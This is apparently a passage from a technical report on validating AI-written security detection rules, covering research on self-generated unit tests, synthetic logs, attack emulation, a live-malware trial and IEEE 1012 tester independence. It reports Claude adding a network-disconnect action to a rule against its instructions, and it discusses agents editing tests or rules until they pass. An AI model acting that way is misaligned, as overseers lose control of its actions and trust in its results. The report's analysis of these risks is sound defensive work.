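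To find those defects, a team has to keep the rule fixed and vary the attack record. A tester can type a wrong password for the emergency account on the real service, or on a test copy, and check what the service logs. The record will contain `denied`, and the rule will not raise an alert. The tester can then repeat the attempt from a phone, through a different sign-in page or after a software update, since any of these might change the record unexpectedly.

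These variations have to come from the service itself, because an agent varying its own composed event would have no reason to change `failed`.

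## What research on self-generated unit tests shows

A unit test runs one piece of a program, usually a single function, on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected answer. Coding agents often write such tests for their own programs. Several research groups have measured how often the expected answers are wrong and how often the tests miss faults.

### How a wrong expected answer misleads repair

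Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, studied the write-test-repair loop with four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. Each model wrote a program and ten tests from the same problem description, then revised the program if it failed any of the tests.

The researchers checked the generated tests against the official solutions. On HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of basic Python problems, 91 to 98% of the test inputs were valid, but only 77 to 90% of the expected answers were right. All ten answers were right for only 44 to 59% of problems. The mistakes clustered on certain problems, which fits the uneven difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. About 90% of GPT-4o's expected answers on HumanEval were right, so if its mistakes had fallen at random, about a third of its test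 sets would have been free of mistakes, but 59% were.

One of the paper's illustrations includes a test with the wrong expected output. The task is to shift the digits of a number to the right, moving those that drop off the end back to the front. If the shift is larger than the number of digits, the program should reverse the digits instead. One test shifts 12345 by 6 and gives "51234" as the expected output, which is the result of an ordinary shift. Because the number has only five digits, the right answer is "54321", which the program returned. A model that changes the program to pass this test will break a part that works. The program does wrongly reverse the digits when the shift equals the number of digits, but none of the three tests in the illustration tries a shift of 5.

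Repair guided by such tests often made programs worse. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more thorough official tests, 89.0% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first attempts were correct. After two rounds of repair using the details of failed tests, 79.3% were correct. The other three models' scores also fell. The drop was smaller when the feedback was only that the program had failed, with Claude's score falling to 86.6%.

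On harder problems, this pass-or-fail verdict alone could help. GPT-4o's success rate on medium problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming tasks, rose from 33.1% to 41.1% after one round. Two thirds of its first attempts were wrong, so a program that failed a test usually was wrong, even if the test was faulty. On the easy problems, 87% of the programs that failed GPT-4o's tests were correct.

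The tests in this study therefore erred most often by rejecting correct programs, which is the opposite of the error a circular test makes. On the medium problems, only about 3% of GPT-4o's faulty programs passed its tests. But few correct programs passed either, so about 31% of the programs that passed were still faulty, compared with 67% of all the model's programs. On the hard problems, between 1% and 3% of each model's programs passed, and all of these were faulty.

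Chen and colleagues also tried a form of repair that doesn't use the expected answers. Software runs the program on a test input and records the value of each variable after each block of code. The model is given these values but not whether the program passed, and has to judge for itself whether the program is right. In the digit-shifting example, the recorded values would include 5 for `num_digits` after the first block. Chen and colleagues report that this method consistently worked better than repair from test results.

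The likely reason is that the values come from the Python interpreter, so they can't contain the model's calculation errors. But the model still compares them with its own reading of the problem, so a misreading could survive. The models in this study date from 2024 and the problems are small, so the error rates may not apply to current agents working on large programs.

### Tests written with the code in view

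The models in that study wrote their tests from the problem description. An agent usually writes tests in the same conversation in which it just wrote the program, with the program still in context. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured the effect of this in *On the risk of coding before testing*.

They first built a collection of faulty programs. Five models (Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the "mini" versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5) wrote ten solutions to each task in three Python benchmarks. The researchers kept programs that ran but gave at least one wrong output, excluding any that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests. They used only the subtlest fault for each task. They counted a fault as detected only if one of the model's tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's reference solution.

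In one condition, the model started a fresh conversation and saw only the task description. In another, the conversation already contained the request for a program and the faulty program as the model's own reply. The tests detected about 25% of faults in the fresh conversation and 14% in the continued one. All five models did worse in the continued conversation, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

Tests written from both the task description and the code did only 1.9 points better on average than tests written from the code alone, and the difference wasn't statistically significant for any model. When given the code, the models seem to take their expected answers mostly from it. Konstantinou and colleagues also asked the models to summarise the code first, reason step by step, or question and correct their own tests. Tests written from the description alone still detected more faults than tests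 produced with any of these methods, by 8 to 26 points depending on the model and method.

The number of tests does not explain the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it had to question its own tests and 4,374 when it worked from the description alone, but the smaller set found more faults. Code coverage does not explain the difference either, since the tests in both workflows ran between 95 and 99% of the programs' lines. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) similarly reports that coverage gave some indication of how many bugs a set of tests would catch if the model had written them from correct code, but that coverage measured on buggy code does not necessarily indicate whether the tests will catch the bug in that code.

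The difference probably lies in the expected answers. Tests written from the description were often less likely than the other tests to use inputs that made the program misbehave, yet they detected more faults. A test can use an input on which the program goes wrong and still miss the fault if its expected answer is that same wrong output. Konstantinou and colleagues did not check the expected answers directly, so they offer this only as a likely explanation.

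These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that few faulty programs passed their own tests. Chen and colleagues included badly broken programs and counted a program as failing if any test rejected it, even a wrong test, whereas Konstantinou and colleagues selected subtle faults and counted only valid tests. The 14% detection rate therefore excludes faulty programs that would fail only a test whose expected answer is wrong, so fewer than 86% would pass all their tests.

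In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) found a similar effect with real bugs. They took 318 Java methods (functions) from 17 open-source projects, each in a buggy version and a version that developers later fixed. Eleven models wrote tests, and two of them did so both with and without extended reasoning. The researchers ran every test on both versions. A test asserts the bug if it passes on the buggy version and fails on the fixed one, and exposes the bug if it fails on the buggy version and passes on the fixed one.

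One of the methods should report whether two pieces of text contain the same characters, even if they are different types of object. The buggy version returned "false" for a `String` and a `StringBuilder` that both contained "abc". A model that had seen this code wrote a test with "false" as the expected result.

Each model wrote an average of about 3,500 tests from the buggy code, of which 138 treated a bug as correct behavior and 104 exposed one. From the fixed code, each wrote an average of 16 tests that treated a bug as correct and 304 that exposed one. Nobody has the fixed code in practice, but the comparison shows how much the buggy code affected the tests.

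Most tests that pass on buggy code are just weak, though. On average, 94% of them also passed on the fixed version, because they never exercised the faulty behaviour. Circular tests, which assert the bug as correct behaviour, made up less than 4% of the total.

A more capable model might not solve the problem. The models that wrote the most bug-exposing tests from fixed code also tended to write the most bug-asserting tests from buggy code, with a correlation of 0.90. This may be because these models are better at working out what the code does, so their tests match its behaviour more closely, whether that behaviour is right or wrong.

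Model-written tests can also check for a program's old behaviour after the program has changed. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, changed existing programs and asked models to write tests for the new versions. On the original programs, the models' tests covered 79.3% of lines and all passed. After changes that altered what a program does, many tests failed, and more than 99% of those passed on the original program, so they still matched the old behaviour. Such a test is useful if the change was accidental, because it reveals the change, but it is out of date if the change was deliberate.

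Haroon and colleagues also changed the text of programs without altering their behaviour, and the tests' coverage and pass rates both fell. They conclude that the models respond mainly to how much the text has changed and do not work out what the change does. The expected answers followed the program too closely in the experiments with buggy code and not closely enough here, so in neither case could a developer rely on them as a description of what the program should do.

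### A specification in place of the code

If seeing the code misleads the test writer, one remedy is to hide the code and supply a specification, a description of what the program should do. Real projects often lack a good specification, so Zhao and colleagues had the model write one as a docstring, a comment that explains a method to other programmers. The model read the buggy method, described what the developers probably intended, and then wrote tests from that docstring without seeing the method's body.

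In a more elaborate version, the model first looked for errors of logic and missing safety checks, and then wrote the docstring as if someone had corrected them. The researchers compared both versions with several alternatives, and these are the average numbers of tests per model:

| What the model saw when writing tests | Tests asserting the bug | Tests exposing the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 138 | 104 |
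| Buggy code and docstring | 146 | 122 |
| Buggy code, with an instruction to look for errors first | 174 | 138 |
| Neither code nor docstring | 64 | 95 |
| Docstring only | 113 | 187 |
| Docstring only, written after looking for errors | 87 | 230 |

Hiding the code was essential, because the model wrote slightly more bug-asserting tests when given both the code and the docstring than when given the code alone. Konstantinou and colleagues similarly found that summarising the code first did not help while the code remained in the prompt. Hiding the code was not enough without a description, because the model then had to guess from the method's name and surroundings. Its tests asserted fewer bugs but also exposed fewer, and many matched neither version of the program.

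The docstring also helped when the model had several attempts. In each round, the model used the error message from any test that failed to run to revise that test. After three rounds, models that saw the buggy code had gained an average of 32 bug-asserting tests and 18 bug-exposing tests, while models that saw the docstring had gained 18 and 36, respectively.

A docstring written from buggy code can describe the bug as correct behavior. In JFreeChart, a library for drawing charts, one method inserts text into a web page but doesn't convert special characters such as quotation marks. The simple docstring included only a note that the text should already be in a safe form when the method receives it. The model wrote three tests from this docstring that asserted the buggy behavior and none that exposed the bug. The docstring written after a search for errors listed the conversion as part of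 the method's job, and the model then wrote five tests that exposed the bug.

Two people inspected all 318 of the more elaborate docstrings from each of two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Coder-Plus. The bug survived in 15% of Gemini's docstrings and 21% of Qwen's, while 62% and 47% described the correct behaviour. The rest did neither. Gemini wrote at least one test asserting the bug for half of its docstrings in which the bug survived, compared with 7% of its other docstrings.

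On average, a model exposed the bug in 45 of the 318 methods when it wrote tests from the buggy code and in 87 when it wrote them from the best docstrings. Better docstrings therefore help, but nearly three quarters of the methods still had no test that exposed the bug. The improved docstrings also raised the share of tests that matched neither the buggy nor the fixed program, from 16% to 18%. The bugs are public, so the models' training data may include the projects' own tests, although Zhao and colleagues argue that recall does not explain the improvement. They also warn that in specialised systems a model may lack the domain knowledge to infer what the developers intended.

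*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) also recommends basing tests on a specification, and concludes that someone still has to make sure the specification is correct. But the specification may not have to be very precise. Konstantinou and colleagues also tried vaguer versions of the MBPP task descriptions, which Akli and colleagues had prepared for a separate study. Tests written from these still detected 11 to 14 points more faults than tests written with the original description and the code. The vaguer descriptions had lost information, whereas a specification that is clear but false could do more harm.

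### When flawed tests still help

A flawed test can still help if the system doesn't treat its result as final. *CodeT* (2022) is an early method that uses a model's tests to choose among the model's programs. The model writes many programs and many tests for one problem, and CodeT runs every program on every test. It groups programs that pass exactly the same tests, ranks the groups by how many programs they contain and how many tests they pass, and picks a program from the top group.

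CodeT can choose a correct program even if some tests are wrong. Suppose four of ten programs are correct, and one of the ten tests has a wrong expected answer. The four correct programs all fail that test, so they stay in the same group. If the other six are each wrong in a different way, each ends up in its own group, and CodeT chooses a correct program. In a repair loop, the same wrong test would cause the model to edit all four correct programs.

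CodeT depends on two assumptions, both stated in the paper: the model produces programs and tests independently, and wrong programs rarely agree with one another. If six of the ten programs contain the same misreading, and most of the tests contain it too, CodeT will choose a faulty program. The experiment by Ron and colleagues with coding agents gives reason to expect some shared errors, because the agents' programs failed together more often than they would by chance.

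CodeT avoids one source of bias because the model writes tests without seeing a finished solution, so it can't copy expected answers from one. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026), which uses CodeT for comparison, reproduces a test-writing prompt that contains only the opening lines of the function. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the same kind of agreement as CodeT to discard bad tests, because asking a model to check its own work did not guarantee correct tests.

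Flawed tests can also help an agent repair existing software. *REAgent* (2026) describes a system that writes out the requirements for a repair before making it. A set of tests counted as correct if it reproduced the reported bug, passed once the official repair was in place, and did not fail on behaviour that should stay the same. When a model wrote tests with no extra guidance, only 13% were correct. With REAgent, the average ranged from 23 to 46% and rose with more iterations. *REAgent* still reports that these imperfect tests substantially improved the results.

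In many cases an agent may use a test to see what the code does rather than to judge whether it is correct. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) examines the tests that agents write while repairing real software and what those tests contribute. It distinguishes assertions, which compare an output with an expected answer, from print statements, which only display a value for the agent to read. A printed value contains no expected answer that could be wrong. An agent that prints `num_digits` gets much the same information as the models that Chen and colleagues allowed to observe their programs running.

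### How far the findings apply to detection rules

None of these experiments involved detection rules. The CTI-REALM and AVDA benchmarks did, but they graded the rules and not the tests an agent wrote for them. An equivalent experiment would need faulty rules, corrected versions and recordings of the attacks. Models would write test events, some after seeing the faulty rule and others after seeing only the threat report. An event would count as asserting the bug if it triggered the faulty rule but not the corrected one. The `forfiles` event that the agent composed, with the bare program name in `Image`, does this. There appears to be no published count of how often agents write such events.

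The finding most likely to carry over to detection rules is that a finished piece of work influences the tests written from it. A Sigma rule in a prompt is text that specifies behaviour, much like a Java method, and there is no obvious reason to expect a model to check one more critically than the other. On this evidence, generating tests from the rule's logic, as Panther recommends, is the weakest way to find a false belief, and step-by-step reasoning or more tests are unlikely to be enough to fix the problem. The size of the effect for Sigma rules is unknown, because detection rates for Python exercises can't predict detection rates for Sigma rules.

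Google's event simulation works from a description, which should help. But that description is a model's interpretation of a threat report, so it is more like the docstrings than the task descriptions in a benchmark. Between 15 and 21% of the docstrings kept the bug, which shows that an intermediate description can pass a mistake on. That range isn't an estimate for Google's tool, because the tool starts from a report rather than a faulty rule.

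The comparison is weaker once the test runs. In the `StringBuilder` example, whoever wrote the test could be wrong about what the method should return, but the Java system determined what it did return. In a composed detection test, the SIEM does execute the query, but the log record stands in for the attacker, Windows and Sysmon. If the agent is wrong about how any of these behave, running the query won't correct the mistake.

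Some unit tests have the same weakness. A developer might test a weather app with an invented reply from the weather service. If the real service calls a field `temp` but both the app and the invented reply call it `temperature`, the test will pass even though the app fails with the real service. Detection rules are more like programs that depend on another system's output than like the self-contained exercises in HumanEval.

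The hard part of a detection test also differs from that of a unit test. Chen and colleagues found that models usually chose valid inputs and had more trouble with the expected answers. In a positive detection test, the expected answer is simply that the rule fires, but the agent has to get the input right, which may mean a dozen field values in the format that a particular sensor writes. Models may therefore reject fewer good rules than good programs, and approve more bad rules than bad programs. This is an inference from how the tests work and would need to be measured.

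The benefit of watching execution extends to detection rules only if the execution includes the attack. A SIEM could show an agent which conditions matched each event, which would help it find logic errors. But for the faulty `forfiles` rule and the composed event, the SIEM would show that both conditions matched, so the agent would see no error to correct. If the agent ran `forfiles` on a Windows machine and read the resulting record, it would see that `Image` contains the full path.

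Hiding the rule from the test writer should also help, but less than hiding the code did in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. A model that sees only the threat report can't copy a mistake from the rule. It might write the full path in its test event because it has seen real Sysmon records, and the faulty rule would then fail. But it might equally write the bare name again, since a threat report seldom specifies the format of a log field. A team could give the test writer the sensor's documentation and a sample record, which would at least show the right format.

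The bigger problem is that each program in these experiments had a fixed right answer, either a reference solution or a developer's later repair, whereas a threat report describes only what some attackers did on one occasion. If the report mentions only PsExec's default service name, `PSEXESVC`, a rule and a test written separately from it could both overlook the `-r` option, which changes that name. Selecting by agreement, as CodeT does, would make this worse, because the rules that look for the default name would form the largest group. The right answer can also change after the test is written, when attackers adopt another tool or a software update alters the logs. Some tests in Haroon and colleagues' study described old behaviour, which suggests that agents may keep writing test records in the old format.

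These studies offer almost no guidance on precision. A unit test can show that a function returns the right output for one input, regardless of how often that input occurs. But a detection rule that wrongly fires on one kind of harmless event may raise one false alarm a year or 200 a night, depending on how often that event occurs on a company's computers. A specification of the attack doesn't include that frequency, so a model can't learn it by reading the threat report more carefully.

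## Generated logs, emulation and real attacks as test evidence

Recording an attack in a laboratory takes time and labour, so security teams often have no suitable logs for testing a new rule. In May 2026, Microsoft's Defender researchers described three ways to generate the logs with a language model instead. They want the generated records to trigger the same detection rules as real attack records would.

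### Attack logs from a language model

The model receives the name of a technique from MITRE ATT&CK and a description of what the attackers did. In Microsoft's example, they ran `forfiles`, disguised parts of their commands with variables and hexadecimal codes, and passed the contents of files to a Python interpreter. The model has to return log entries with the program's name, the program that started it, the command line and other fields.

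The simplest method uses a series of expert-written prompts that instruct the model to reason like a cybersecurity researcher and build up the attack over several turns. A second model judges whether the result is realistic. This worked in simple cases but had trouble with multi-stage attacks. The researchers then divided the work among three agents that run in a repeating cycle. A generator writes the logs, an evaluator criticises them, and an improver suggests changes.

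They also tried reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding better outputs. A judge model compares each generated record with the real record of the attack, giving partial credit if the meaning is the same and penalizing text that isn't identical. This training needs many labelled recordings, but the researchers had only hundreds. They expanded these to thousands by rewording the attack descriptions, swapping program names and reordering command options.

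Microsoft tested the prompts and the three-agent loop on three sets of recorded attacks. Its threat researchers supplied ten simulations, each with a single objective, such as detecting the theft of credentials from Windows servers. The Security Datasets Project, an open-source collection, provided records from several platforms. ATLASv2, a research dataset, contains logs, including Sysmon, Windows security and web browser logs, from ten multi-stage attacks on two Windows virtual machines. Microsoft used only the malicious activity from ATLASv2.

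The main score was recall, the share of the expected attack records that the model produced. A judge model matched generated records to real ones by comparing the program's name, the parent program's name and the meaning of the command line. The three-agent loop scored far higher than the prompts on all three datasets, and it did best with reasoning models.

A high score does not show that a rule would fire on the real attack. According to Microsoft, the judge can accept `forfiles.exe` as a match for `D:\Windows\System32\forfiles.exe`. In the earlier worked example, the faulty `forfiles` rule fired on an event with the bare name in `Image`, while the corrected rule did not. The judge would count such a generated record as correct, but a team that tested on it would keep the faulty rule and reject the corrected one. A rule can also depend on fields that the judge does not compare, such as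 `OriginalFileName` or the user's account. Recall also ignores surplus records, so producing a wrong record alongside the right one does not lower a model's score.

Microsoft's researchers acknowledge much of this. The three-agent loop often got the order of events and the links between parent and child programs right, but its logs still differed noticeably from real ones in process paths, command-line arguments and service names. The researchers say this limits the use of the logs for testing how well detections work. Rules often depend on such details, as with the wrong path that broke the `forfiles` test and the service name that PsExec's `-r` option changes. The researchers recommend synthetic logs for early design and testing, alongside laboratory work.

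Reinforcement learning might correct the format, because it penalises the near-misses that the recall judge accepts. A model that had learned from real records that a field holds a full path could apply that knowledge to attacks nobody has recorded. Microsoft calls its experiments promising but concludes that the method needs substantial labelled data. A more direct measure of quality would be to run a set of rules on each real record and its generated counterpart, then count how often the verdicts differ. This would catch the missing path while ignoring differences that no rule depends on.

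### Logs from a conventional program

In EvidenceForge, an open-source tool from Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, an AI assistant helps a person plan an attack scenario and writes the computers, users, network and attack steps into a configuration file. An ordinary Python script then produces the logs, with identical output on every run. Talos divided the work this way because thousands of cross-referenced values would be too many for even a capable language model to handle, and invented field values would make the logs unfit for their purpose.

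The script stores each event once in an internal record and translates it into more than 20 log formats, including Sysmon and firewall logs, so a process has the same ID wherever it appears. The script also adds events that must happen first. For example, a computer has to look up a named server's address before connecting to it, so the lookup appears in the logs a moment before the connection.

EvidenceForge also omits network traffic that no sensor could have observed. Its script determines this from the configuration file, which specifies where the network sensors are and which parts of the network they watch. Suppose an attacker moves between two office computers, but the only sensor watches the company's internet connection. A language model asked to generate the attack's logs might well include the connection between the computers because it is in the threat report. EvidenceForge would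 omit it, so a rule that relied on it would not fire, just as it would not on the real network.

That result is reliable only if the configuration is accurate. If the agent that wrote the rule also plans the scenario, and wrongly believes that a sensor watches the office network, it will include that sensor in the configuration and the rule will fire. The visibility check that Cisco Talos describes also covers only network sensors, so it would not reveal that a company's Windows machines leave command lines out of their logs.

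The log format now depends on the tool's developers instead of the rule's author. If their script writes a full path in Sysmon's `Image` field, the faulty `forfiles` rule will fail. If they have misunderstood a field, every dataset will contain the same error. A wrong value in the internal record will also be repeated in all the logs. The Knight and Leveson experiment suggests that a separate author will catch many mistakes but not all.

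EvidenceForge also generates harmless activity, such as backups, web browsing, scheduled jobs and events that only look suspicious. Its simulated users work in bursts and log in heavily on Monday mornings. This activity is a much better negative test than one invented event, but it will include the nightly `forfiles` cleanup only if someone thought to add it. Cisco Talos recommends the output for training and testing but says it does not replace production telemetry.

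### Letting the computer write the record

In adversary emulation, an agent may write the attack script, but the operating system runs the commands and the sensor writes the record. The agent no longer chooses the value of `Image`, so a real run of `forfiles` would expose the faulty rule.

The script still has to do something that attackers do. *Operation Desert Hydra* is one practitioner's project to detect the hacking group MuddyWater. At first, its simulations put the marker `DH-SIM-0001` into the `CommandLine` field, and its queries searched for that marker. The queries found it, but they would have missed a real attack in which a Windows script launches PowerShell with encoded commands. The project's notes, *Production Scars*, call this "a tautology, not a detection". The practitioner then rewrote the simulations to launch realistic chains of programs and rewrote the queries to look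 for those chains.

Even a realistic script covers only the variant its author chose. An agent that doesn't know PsExec's `-r` option can change the service name will run the tool with the default name. The resulting log record will be genuine, but it gives no information about attacks that use another name.

A rule can also fail an emulation test because the simulation is broken. One rule in *Production Scars* looked for a program loading a malicious DLL, a file of code that programs share. The simulation used a four-byte dummy file, which Windows would not load, so Sysmon had nothing to record. Another simulation tried to contact the messaging service Telegram from a virtual machine that had no direct route to the internet. The notes describe both rules as sound, though no run has shown either one firing. They give each rule a coverage score of 3 instead of 5 because it lacks laboratory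 proof. An agent told to edit its rule until the test passes could damage a good rule because the simulation was broken.

Emulation can reveal that a company's computers don't log an event, but only if the test machine has the same settings as those computers. An agent that builds its own test machine may turn on logging that its rule needs but the company's computers lack. The rule will then pass its tests but never fire on those computers. *Minimum Telemetry Requirements*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, advises teams to run emulations to check that their chosen log sources are enough in practice, and to document any remaining gaps.

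Missing logs are a familiar problem in rules already in use. Help Net Security's *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (2026) reports a study by the security vendor Conifers of 14,652 detections among its customers. In the average organisation, 47% needed attention. Some relied on data that had stopped arriving or changed format, and others searched tables that didn't contain the right events. The customers' dashboards still showed all of them as deployed. The 47% also includes duplicate and noisy rules, so it is not the share of rules that could never fire.

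Errors can also occur as a log record travels to the SIEM. GitLab (2026) argues that inserting made-up logs into a SIEM skips the path from the log source, one of the stages most prone to error. Its test system runs attack scripts, such as one that resets an administrator's password, at random times each week in a staging environment, a separate copy of GitLab's systems used for testing. It then checks that the expected alert passes through the SIEM and reaches the security team's tools. This can catch a broken connection or a changed log format if the fault also affects the staging environment.

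Google Cloud's event simulation tool writes events directly in the common format that Google's rules search, so it doesn't use the sensor that would normally produce the raw log. Google says it checks the parsing of raw logs separately, when the agent generates the events.

### Where the attack script comes from

An agent can base its script on the rule, the threat report or an existing library. The rule is the least independent of the three. For example, *Fake Claude site installs malware that gives attackers access to your computer* (2026), a page from the rule distributor SOC Prime, includes a simulation meant to produce "the exact telemetry expected by the detection logic". On that page, SOC Prime credits several of its rules to "SOC Prime AI Rules" but doesn't say who or what wrote the simulation.

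In the attack that SOC Prime summarises, a fake download page installs a script that copies `NOVUpdate.exe`, `avk.dll` and an encrypted data file into the Windows Startup folder, where programs run each time the user logs in. The simulation instead downloads `NOVUpdate.exe` and `avk.dll` into a temporary folder and runs `NOVUpdate.exe` from there. Its web address is a placeholder, so neither file can be downloaded until someone supplies a working address.

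The page doesn't include the rule that the simulation should trigger. A hypothetical rule that looks for the files in the temporary folder would pass a working version of this simulation but miss the reported attack, while one that looks in the Startup folder, as SOC Prime itself advises defenders to do, would catch the attack but fail the simulation. The wrong rule would pass even though the operating system would write authentic records in both cases.

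A script based on the threat report would copy the files into the Startup folder, so it would expose a rule that had confused the two locations. However, a report rarely includes every command, so the agent has to guess the rest. If it also wrote the rule, it is likely to make the same guesses in the script as in the rule.

Library scripts have the advantage of usually predating the rule. *Agentic AI Security* (Ballmer, 2026) describes a pipeline that David Burkett, a researcher at Corelight Labs, designed around the security platform LimaCharlie. One agent reads a threat report and looks for behaviour to detect, and another writes rules and deploys them to the platform. LimaCharlie's Atomic Red Team extension then carries out an attack technique on a test machine to see whether the rules fire. Another agent watches the number of alerts and can disable a rule that raises too many false alarms.

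Each stage must pass a check before the next begins, so a rule that looks sensible but doesn't fire during the attack goes no further. This is an improvement on asking a model whether the rule looks right. Ballmer reports no results from the pipeline, so it is unclear how many faulty rules the checks would stop.

Someone still has to choose the script, and a script that demonstrates a general technique may differ from the attack in the report. For instance, Atomic Red Team's `forfiles` test uses only the `/c` spelling. The Atomic Red Team library is also public, so a model may have learned about the technique from the same scripts. The *Desert Hydra* project's *Limitations* page warns that laboratory simulations do not prove that the behaviour matches the attackers' live operations, or that a harmless stand-in is equivalent to their malware.

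The engineer in another LimaCharlie article reverses the usual order. He runs an Atomic Red Team script and looks at the telemetry before writing the rule, so he doesn't have to guess what the fields contain. But to test the rule, he would need a different script for the same technique, because he wrote the rule to match the first script's records.

### A trial with live malware

In *Threat Hunting to Detection Engineering, Part 2*, LimaCharlie engineer Botelho (2026) tried handing nearly the whole process to Claude. Botelho picked a file from Malware Bazaar, a public collection of malware. Claude began with static analysis, which examines a program without running it. The file was a self-extracting archive that silently unpacks four files and launches three of them. Claude wrote eight detection rules from this analysis.

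Claude then set up a Windows machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud, installed LimaCharlie's sensor and ran the malware. Four of the eight rules did not fire. After Claude investigated and changed the rules, all eight fired. The cloud resources for the whole exercise cost about $0.36, not counting Botelho's Claude subscription.

The first run is the better evidence because Claude had studied the file but had not seen the records produced by running it. Each rule was therefore a prediction of what the malware would do and how the sensor would record it. The four rules that did not fire could have passed if Claude had written the test events from the same analysis.

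The count does not show what was wrong with those four. LimaCharlie's *D&R Rule Building Guidebook* explains that a rule on that platform names a type of event, a path to one of its fields, a comparison and a value. A mistake in any of these can keep a rule from firing. A rule can also fail to fire because the malware didn't perform the behaviour on that machine. Claude's analysis listed evasion among the file's features, and some malware limits what it does when it detects a laboratory. In that case the original rule may have been sound, and an edit that made it fire could have replaced a useful condition with a worse one.

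By the second run, Claude had the records from the first and could edit the rules to match them. The malware was the same file, so a score of eight out of eight mainly shows that the edits worked. The second run could still have exposed some mistakes. For example, Claude reported that the malware contacted random domains, so a rule that relied on a domain copied from the first run would have failed if the malware contacted a different one in the second.

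The second run could not show whether the rules would catch a different version of the malware. In the extreme case, a rule that looks for a file's hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents, will fire on the same file every time but miss a copy in which the attacker has changed a single byte. To test the repaired rules properly, Botelho would have needed a related sample that Claude had not seen.

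This was also one vendor's trial of one file. If the eight rules were independent, four failures would give a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 84% for the true failure rate. The rules are not independent, because one misunderstanding of the malware could stop several of them from firing. When Botelho ran the same file several times with the same prompts, no two runs produced identical output. The trial also offers little evidence about false alarms, because a new test machine has almost no ordinary activity.

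An agent that runs the test can also interfere with it. LimaCharlie reports that in an earlier demonstration of the same workflow, Claude added an action to a rule that would disconnect the machine from the network, although its instructions excluded this. If a rule did that during a test, the malware could not make its later connections, and the rules written to detect those connections would not trigger.

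### Which false beliefs each kind of evidence can expose

The table covers four assumptions that a rule and its test can share. "Yes" means that a false assumption can cause a failure, but may not always. "If configured alike" means that it can do so only if the test machine has the same logging settings as the company's own computers.

| Evidence | Field name or format | Form of the attack | Whether the event is logged | Ordinary activity |
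|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events that the rule's author composed | No | No | No | No |
| Attack logs from a language model | Unreliably | Only variants in the description | No | No |
| Logs from a program such as EvidenceForge | Yes, if the program has the format right | Only variants in the scenario | For network sensors, if their positions are right | Only activity in the scenario |
| Emulation with a script based on the rule | Yes | No | Yes, if configured alike | No |
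| Emulation with a script based on the threat report | Yes | Only variants the agent finds in the report | Yes, if configured alike | No |
| Emulation with a library script | Yes | Only variants in the library | Yes, if configured alike | No |
| Live malware, first run | Yes | Yes, for that sample | Yes, if configured alike | No |
| Live malware, same sample after repair | Little beyond the first run | Only differences between runs | Little beyond the first run | No |
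| The company's own past logs | Only if they contain the attack | Only if they contain the attack | Shows which log sources and fields are present | Yes |

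## Separating the author from the validator

Botelho's malware trial used real telemetry, but one agent still decided what to test and when a rule was good enough. A team can give those decisions to a validator, either a second agent or a person. How many mistakes the validator catches depends on what it still shares with the author.

### Five ways to separate them

The easiest way to separate the author from the validator is to use a fresh context, where the same model writes the tests in a new conversation without seeing the rule or the reasoning behind it. This prevents the model from copying errors from its finished rule into the tests. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, unit tests from a fresh conversation caught more faults. A fresh context doesn't help with mistakes that the model makes every time. If it habitually puts a bare program name in Sysmon's `Image` field,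 it will do so in both conversations.

A second agent can also be instructed to attack the rule instead of writing it. If told to list harmless activity that would trigger the `forfiles` rule, it may list the nightly log cleanup, which the authoring agent missed. This catches oversights, where the model could have produced the relevant fact but wasn't prompted to, but it doesn't supply facts that the model lacks.

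Using a different model can remove errors that come from one model's training. The benefit depends on how often two models make the same mistake, which researchers have measured for other tasks.

A validator with different information can catch errors that come from the author's sources. An agent that has only a threat report may overlook PsExec's `-r` option, but a validator that also has the tool's manual could find it. For questions about log format, a recorded event is even better, because it shows what the `Image` field contains even if both models are wrong about it.

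The last separation gives only the validator authority to choose the tests and declare the result. This stops an author from deleting a failing event or editing it until the rule matches. It does not correct false beliefs, and it can make the validator's mistakes harder to fix. If a validator had written the earlier `forfiles` test with the bare program name, the author could not have fixed the test, even though it rejects the corrected rule.

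A system can have many agents but little separation between them. Suppose three agents have different roles but use the same model and work from the same summary of a threat report. If the summary names the wrong folder, all three will look in the wrong folder.

### Independence in the IEEE 1012 standard

Engineers faced the same question about human testers long before language models. IEEE, an engineering association, covers it in IEEE 1012, a standard for checking that software meets its specification and serves its purpose. IEEE (2005) defines independence by technical, managerial and financial parameters. IEEE (2025) is a newer edition of the standard.

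Technical independence requires testers who took no part in development and who form their own understanding of the problem. They should also use their own test tools, or first check any shared tool for errors that could hide errors in the software. If the author and the validator of a detection rule will both use a log generator such as EvidenceForge, the team should first compare the generator's output with real records.

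This parameter covers giving the tester a fresh context and different information. It covers using a different model only by extension, because the standard assumes that a new tester is a new person with a different education and different habits. A new conversation with the same model doesn't provide those differences.

Managerial independence puts the testers in a separate organisation. They choose what to test, how and when, and they report their findings without needing the developers' approval. This is close to authority over the tests. Financial independence, which none of the five separations covers, gives the testers a budget that the developers can't divert. This matters for agents too, because emulating an attack in a laboratory takes more computing than composing a log record. If the author and the validator share one computing allowance, the emulation is an obvious thing to cut.

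IEEE lists five common arrangements and grades each one. The last column below adds a comparable arrangement for detection rules.

| Form | Technical | Managerial | Financial | Comparable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous | An outside company tests the rules and reports to the customer |
| Modified | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous | Outside testers report to the manager responsible for the rules |
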